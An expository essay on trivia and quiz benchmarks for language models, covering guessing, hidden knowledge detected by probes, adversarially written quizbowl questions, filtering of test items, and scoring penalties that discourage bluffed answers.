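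Popular culture is a weak point for many smaller models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open models 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French from a quiz website. The models did best on history and geography and worst on subjects such as music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 answered correctly when asked the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville. Only four did when asked what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant, though many people would find that question much easier.

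The models averaged 60 per cent on beginner questions and 48 on expert ones, where random guessing gives 25. In a small trial, five French speakers answered questions on the six topics where the models had scored highest and the six where they had scored lowest. The models did better than the people on the first six topics and worse on the other six. On those low-scoring topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to chance throughout. Mosolova and Seddah take this as a sign that difficulty works differently for models. But part of this pattern follows from how they chose the topics, since a model that is already near chance on beginner questions can hardly do worse on expert ones.

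Some models also did better in one language than in another. Granite-4.1-30B scored 53 per cent on 3,300 questions in English and 43 per cent on the same questions in Italian, although its training included both languages. A person who speaks two languages can usually express a fact in either, but some of what this model had learned evidently depended on the language of the question.

### What trivia skill says about a person

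A person who does well at quizzes has usually read widely, paid attention at school and followed the news. For most people, a good score is a sign that they also know much that the quiz doesn't cover. Few people would learn that Michael Faraday was a bookbinder's apprentice without also learning something about electricity. Gor and colleagues credit the best quizbowl players with deep knowledge and a talent for lateral thinking.

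A high quiz score suggests wider knowledge because learning isolated facts takes people a long time. Noever and McKee calculate that reading and answering every clue in their collection, at 15 seconds each, would take about 2,200 hours, or a year of full-time work. Anyone with that much time could learn several subjects properly. The score is a less reliable sign for contestants who study frequency lists and flashcards, because they can raise their scores without learning much else.

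Language models can learn isolated facts easily because they train on so much text. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model may have learned about Faraday's apprenticeship from a biography, a quiz archive or both, and its answer doesn't show which. We have observed a connection between trivia and wider learning in people, but we can't assume that it also holds for models. A student who got 88 per cent of science clues right could probably solve some science problems. Qwen2.5-14B may be able to as well, but we would need a different test to find out.

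Noever and McKee draw a broader conclusion. They imagine a castaway who finds the model on a flash drive and asks it how to make water safe, find north or rotate crops. The model may well give good advice, but its *Jeopardy!* score doesn't show that. A clue describes a thing and the player names it. For example, a clue might describe the tree whose bark contains the compound from which aspirin is made. But a castaway with a headache needs to know that willow bark could help, how to recognise a willow and how much bark to use.

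### Knowledge that a score misses

Quiz scores can also be too low. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model has stored but doesn't give as answers. They measured knowledge of a fact by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer ranks higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

One way to rank the answers is by how likely the model is to produce them. Another is to use a probe, a simple program trained to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks the answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

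They asked, for example, which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's model Gemma 2 produced two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. BMW has an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. By these probabilities, the right answer ranked higher in only three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its K was 1.

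Gekhman and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. On average, the probe's K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first when the researchers added it to the list.

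Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, as GPT-4o's results on paper authorship showed, so the probe may be measuring a weaker kind of knowledge. It may also use cues in the names. The researchers chose relations they considered hard to guess, but the name "Volvo B58" contains the manufacturer. Poerner and colleagues removed such questions from LAMA for that reason. The experiment also needed too much computation to repeat on large models, so hidden knowledge may be more or less common in them.

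Reasoning can add some of what a model leaves out of a quick answer. On *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave both documented answers 14 percentage points more often with reasoning turned on. But the smallest models in another family gave complete answers slightly less often when they reasoned.

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the words to which a model gave the highest probability just before it answered. When asked for the capital of Washington state, a model may output "Seattle" while also giving a high probability to "Olympia", the right answer. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3-8B's top-ranked word was right 17.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of its top five was right 57.9 per cent of the time. The second figure is too high because the researchers counted any word or part of a word that shared three consecutive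 letters with the answer, so "New" would count as correct for New Orleans.

In both the Seattle and BMW examples, a strong association made the model give a wrong answer even though there were signs it had stored the right one. Associations can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

Caution can lower a score too. Tao and colleagues had told the models they could answer "unsure". With that reply blocked, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on questions about the most popular subjects rose from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent. The model probably knew some of the extra right answers but had been too cautious to give them. Others may have been lucky guesses, since it had to guess more often.

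## Writing and scoring questions so that guessing does not pay

Setters can make guessing less rewarding by changing the questions or penalizing wrong answers. Some changes remove one shortcut from an existing collection. For example, Cao and colleagues evened out how often each answer appears in WIKI-UNI, and Poerner and colleagues deleted revealing names from LAMA. Quiz writers have worked on the problem for longer, and their main remedy is to put the hard clues first.

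### Hard clues first

Quizbowl players can interrupt a question as it is being read, and the one who needs the fewest clues gets the points. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) uses a question about Paris to explain why skilled writers start with clues that few players will recognise. If the question began "this capital of France", the player who buzzed fastest would win it. *Jeopardy!* contestants have to wait until the host has finished reading, so those who know the answer race to buzz first.

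Answering the *Magic Flute* question after its first sentence requires knowing that Schikaneder, the librettist, also played Papageno at the premiere. Later sentences mention a padlocked mouth and the tests that Tamino undergoes. A player who has never heard the opera can still answer after the last sentence by connecting Mozart with a magic flute, but scores nothing if an opponent has already answered.

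The order of the clues also lets researchers measure how early a program can answer. Rodriguez and colleagues tested several programs on championship questions. They also used records of when people had answered similar questions to estimate how often each program would beat an average player if it buzzed at the ideal moment.

| Program | Right after the first sentence | Right after the whole question | Chance of beating a player |
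|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 6.2% | 54.5% | 38.8% |
| Deep averaging network | 8.3% | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| BERT | 9.3% | 47.0% | 31.6% |

The word-matching program has the highest final score and BERT the lowest, but after one sentence the order is reversed. The final scores also don't show how poorly all of these programs handled the hard clues. The word-matching program still had the best chance of beating a player, so it must have overtaken the others well before the end.

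Ordering a question's clues does not remove those reused from old questions. All the programs correctly answered a question about the Mughal emperors after its first sentence, which mentioned miniatures for a story collection called *Tales of a Parrot*. An old question had mentioned miniatures for the same book under its original title, the *Tutinama*.

The order also reflects what people find obscure. Few people have memorised every aria in Puccini's operas, but a program can easily link "Un Bel Di" to *Madama Butterfly*. Wallace and colleagues note that "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program needs one rule to answer them. The format also requires expert writers and long questions, and it would make poor television because viewers couldn't play along if contestants kept interrupting.

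### Writing against a machine

Wallace and colleagues let question writers see which clues made a question easy for a program. As a writer typed, the screen showed the program's top five guesses, the point where it first had the right answer, and the words that had influenced it most. The writers came from the quizbowl community, and the researchers offered prizes for questions used in live matches.

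One writer was working on a question about Johannes Brahms. In the first draft, the writer used the clue that Karl Ferdinand Pohl had shown this composer some pieces on which the composer based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The program answered correctly straight away, and the writer saw that Pohl's name was in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer then replaced the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the program guessed Chopin. It changed its answer to Brahms when a later sentence gave the title of the variations, so the writer put the title into German.

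In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. In the first round, they tried to write questions that a word-matching program would get wrong. These questions also reduced the accuracy of a deep averaging network, whose guesses the writers had never seen, from 54.1 to 32.4 per cent.

People did not have this trouble with the new questions. In a test with 60 of them and 60 ordinary questions, experienced players got 89.7 per cent of the new ones right and 84.2 per cent of the ordinary ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the players also answered the new questions significantly earlier. In live play, a leading quizbowl program had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on the new ones.

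The writers mostly removed familiar associations rather than simply picking rare answers. Their answers had appeared in 14.9 training questions on average, compared with 16.9 for ordinary test questions. In a sample of 100 questions, 38 reworded a known clue, 26 used a new one and 25 required several steps of reasoning (some did more than one of these). One clue says that a building dedicated to this man was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The programs answered Martin Luther King, but the building is the Lincoln Memorial, so the correct answer is Abraham Lincoln.

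Writers said the screen was most useful for exposing stock clues. One learned from the program that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna.

Some of the questions exploited one program's quirks instead. In a second round, writers could also write against a neural network. Questions that fooled the word-matching program also fooled the neural networks, but questions written against the neural network barely affected the word-matching program. For example, the neural network could identify Tiananmen Square from a mention of the newspaper *World Economic Herald*, but failed when the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joke about a poster that runs from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. The added clue showed how easily an irrelevant phrase could distract the network, but barely tested what the network knew.

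### Whether such questions stay hard

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measured how the difficulty of these questions changed as models improved. Their score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where μ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. The more the experts' chances of success differ, the larger δ is, which lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. κ is higher if the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. A positive score means that the question favours people.

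They compared four collections, using ten models released up to 2024.

| Collection | People's lead (μ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, by Sung and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questions by Wallace and colleagues' writers | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2, claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step questions | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The questions from Wallace and colleagues' project had the highest score of the four sets against the models of 2020. By 2024 they were much easier for models, though people still did slightly better on them. Models had done better than people on FM2 and Bamboogle since 2022. Bamboogle includes questions like "Who directed the highest grossing film?", which require two facts but are easy to split into parts.

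AdvQA held up best, partly because its questions are more indirect. One asks which play you get by subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Both are among the Seven Sisters, a group of American colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. But Sung and colleagues' writers produced the questions in 2023, so AdvQA had had less time to go out of date.

A positive score also doesn't mean the questions were hard for the best model. Sung and colleagues counted a model as skilled if it was better than the average of the ten they tested, which included much weaker models from earlier years. They tested no models newer than 2024, so AdvQA may well be easy for today's models.

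This remedy takes a lot of expert work to repeat. In a trial, crowdworkers wrote too many ambiguous questions, so Sung and colleagues recruited trivia experts. An editor and eight expert teams then helped cut 399 submissions to 182 usable questions.

### Keeping the questions that programs miss

An easier way to get hard questions is to write many and discard those that some programs can answer. The Challenge part of ARC, the school science test, kept questions that both a retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program got wrong. This removes questions that either program can answer by matching clue words to an answer, and nobody has to work out which words were the clues. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, kept those that the leading models of its time got wrong.

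For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a program to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, medicine and software. They used models from many companies to check that the questions were hard enough.

Filtering makes a test hard for the models used as filters, but the effect fades as models improve. SimpleQA's creators set out to write questions that would be hard for the best models of 2024, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* reports that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50 per cent. Harder questions are also not necessarily harder to guess. A filter discards questions that models answer correctly, whether they knew the answer or guessed it, and keeps a guessable question if the models happened to guess wrong.

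A more serious problem is that filtering selects for mistakes. Suppose a setter has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. A model that gives the true answer to one of those 50 is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. If no model happens to give any of the wrong official answers, the filter keeps all 50.

| Sound questions the model gets right | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the new test |
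|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The better the model, the worse the resulting test. Ambiguous and unanswerable questions survive for the same reason.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger explain that such errors matter most in questions that some programs get right and others get wrong, because only those questions help rank the programs. If the errors fall there, few questions are left to decide the order. In one simulation, telling two programs apart reliably took about 2,500 questions if all of them were useful, but 15,000 if three-quarters were too easy, too hard or faulty.

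As a safeguard, people can check the questions that the filter keeps. For a test called MADQA, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) checked every question that no model or human tester had answered. The researchers replaced fewer than 1 per cent of the questions, mostly because of typing errors, and extended the accepted answers for fewer than 5 per cent. They also reserved a fifth of the final test for questions that no current model could answer, so that it would stay useful as models improved. Cheng and colleagues required every answer to have explicit support in Wikipedia, which should prevent many wrong answer keys. Researchers made *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned version of SimpleQA, partly because some official answers in the original were wrong.

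Repairing an ambiguous question can make it easier to guess. Jackson and colleagues' program first generated a question about which case dealt with "remoteness of damage in contract law", but several cases fit that description. The corrected version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. This leaves only one right answer, but the court and year also let a guesser rule out nearly every other case.

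Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggest borrowing another practice from quiz tournaments. Each year, organisers would write a small new test, have all the programs answer it at the same time and then publish the questions. Developers could dispute the official answers before the organisers ranked the programs. Programs also couldn't score points by storing old questions, though the organisers would have to pay for new ones every year.

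### Taking away the documents

Many recent tests give a model documents or data and ask it to find the answer there. Researchers can measure guessing on these tests by withholding the material, just as others measured it on multiple-choice tests by hiding the question.

MADQA has 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files, including financial reports and government papers. The researchers gave six leading models only the questions and told them to guess. The models got 11.2 per cent right on average, ranging from 9.1 per cent for Claude Haiku to 15.2 per cent for GPT-5. The researchers attribute about 3 points of the average to luck on questions with two possible answers, such as which of two lesson plans suggests a lower instructor ratio. They attribute the other 8 to facts the models remembered from training, since the documents were public.

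The second figure probably includes some guesses. A model can guess a year or the name of a government department without having seen the document, and a correct guess looks the same as a remembered answer. Either way, the models could not have answered most of the questions without the files.

When a model scores over 80 per cent with the documents, the researchers attribute the additional 70 points to "genuine comprehension". That goes too far, because a model given the right page may still answer by picking the only dollar amount on it. The researchers did test one shortcut, which was to search the files for phrases from the question. Searches for three-word phrases returned about one page per question but missed about half of the pages containing the evidence.

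Some data-analysis tests depend much less on their data files than others. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld the data from three collections of tasks. Performance fell by 86.8 per cent on DAEval, but by only 44.4 per cent on DiscoveryBench and 40.5 per cent on QRData. A model could apparently reach many of the right conclusions from what it already knew about the subject or from the wording of the question.

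Nie and colleagues then removed every task that at least three of five models could solve without the data. This filter works well for tasks with numerical answers, which are hard to guess, but badly for yes-or-no questions. If five models guess independently at random, at least three will be right half the time, so the filter would discard half of the sound yes-or-no questions, and the rest would be just as easy to guess. With four options per question, it would discard about 10 per cent.

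Setters can find some of these faults without any models by trying to answer their own questions, which quiz organisers call playtesting. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite a question from the reading test SQuAD that begins "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country". Anyone can ignore the rest of the question, search the passage for "Canada" and find the answer, Australia, next to it.

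### When a wrong answer costs points

None of these remedies gives anyone a reason not to guess. Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so even a guess with a tiny chance of being right is worth making. A penalty changes that. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t points and no answer scores 0. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to gain

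p × 1 − (1 − p) × t = p(1 + t) − t

points by giving it. This is above zero only if

p > t / (1 + t)

| Marking rule | Penalty t | Answer if more confident than |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0 | 0% |
| Four-option exam that deducts a third of a mark | 1/3 | 25% |
| Quizbowl, 10 points won or 5 lost | 1/2 | 33% |
| *Jeopardy!* and AA-Omniscience | 1 | 50% |
| Stricter rule | 3 | 75% |
| Very strict rule | 9 | 90% |

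The exam's penalty, like the correction for guessing, makes a random guess worth nothing on average. Guessing after ruling out one option still raises the expected score, because the chance of being right is then one in three. Balepur and colleagues describe two alternatives that give credit for partial knowledge. Test-takers can state how confident they are in each option, or cross out wrong options until they are no longer sure. Examiners seldom use these methods with people because they may cause stress, which the researchers do not consider a problem when testing language models.

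In a game, the thresholds also depend on the opponents. A quizbowl player who interrupts with a wrong answer loses 5 points and lets the other team hear the rest of the question. If that team is then certain to earn its 10 points, the mistake leaves the player's team 15 points worse off against its opponents than if nobody had answered. This makes t 1.5 and raises the threshold to 60 per cent.

### Watson's threshold

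Watson used a threshold on *Jeopardy!*, where a wrong answer costs the value of the clue. Whether it buzzed depended on its estimated confidence in its best answer and on the state of the game. Ferrucci and colleagues reported in 2010 that when Watson attempted the 70 per cent of clues it was most confident about, it got about 85 per cent right.

If all clues had the same value, Watson would get 59.5 out of 100 right and 10.5 wrong, for a net gain of 49. If it answered all 100 and got 70 right, it would gain only 40. It would be right on about 35 per cent of the 30 clues it skipped, which is below the 50 per cent needed to break even.

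A threshold is useful only if confidence predicts accuracy well. Ferrucci and colleagues also tested a program that used only text search, with the search engine's scores as its confidence. The program was hardly more accurate on its high-scoring answers than on the rest, so it had no good way to choose which clues to skip.

Rodriguez and colleagues had the same difficulty in quizbowl, because their neural network was often more confident than it should have been. A program that buzzed whenever this confidence passed a fixed level had a game score of −9.98, while ideal timing would have scored 2.19. A second program, which learned from how the network's guesses changed as the question went on, scored −1.01. On a question about the clarinet, the first program buzzed too early and answered "bassoon". The second waited a little longer and gave the right answer, still well before any human player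 did.

### Marking that rewards bluffing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary marking encourages models to make things up. On any test that gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer the guesser. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

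They looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give some. A separate test of made-up answers won't help much, in their view, as long as the best-known rankings reward guessing. They want existing tests to add a penalty and to state the confidence required in the instructions. To set the threshold at c, the penalty has to be c / (1 − c). (For 75 per cent, they give a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

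Stating the threshold matters because the best strategy depends on it. A model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer should give it if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but not if it is 3. It can adapt to either penalty if the instructions state the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues argue that incentives keep models bluffing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some experimental support. During training, the researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when they were unsure. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Changing the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and made-up answers, so developers still have to decide how many right answers they are willing to give up.

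### Scores with a penalty

AA-Omniscience subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100, so its index runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident.

These are some of the results from the test's launch in November 2025. The shares of wrong answers, and the index for all but Claude 4.1 Opus, are calculated from the rounded rates that Jackson and colleagues report.

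| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | about −10 |

By the usual measure, GPT-5 and Grok 4 would share first place. With the penalty, GPT-5 falls below Haiku, which answered far fewer questions correctly but guessed less often. Only three of the 36 models had a positive index, so a program that answered nothing would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this oddity. The result makes sense if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, since most of these models would then have done more harm than good.

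The ranking also depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer had lost 3 points, the same answers would have put Haiku ahead of Opus, with scores of about −50 and −58. But the models might have answered fewer questions if they had been told about the higher penalty, so their actual ranking might have been different. "Confident" is also open to interpretation. A model that answers only when it is 90 per cent sure skips questions where it is 60 per cent sure, although answering each of those would gain 0.2 points on average under the scoring used.

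### Confident mistakes

A penalty discourages a guess only if the guesser recognises that it is doubtful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing and that confident answers can be wrong. Asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, a program that relied on search-engine scores would have said Bolivia instead of Argentina, the correct answer, because the news had often covered a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia. A program that was 95 per cent sure of Bolivia would give that answer under any penalty below 19 points.

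Penalties for wrong answers do not discourage guessing by association when the association is usually right. Someone who says "Ibsen" whenever a clue mentions a Norwegian playwright will be right often enough to justify confidence, and will gain points under all the rules in the table of penalties.

To discourage guessing by association, a setter has to write questions on which it fails, such as the clue about the "I Have a Dream" speech. Quizbowl players dislike misleading openings, but this clue is fair because only Lincoln fits it. If wrong answers are penalized, a player who says "King" on hearing the name of the speech loses points, while one who works out that it was given at the Lincoln Memorial gains them.
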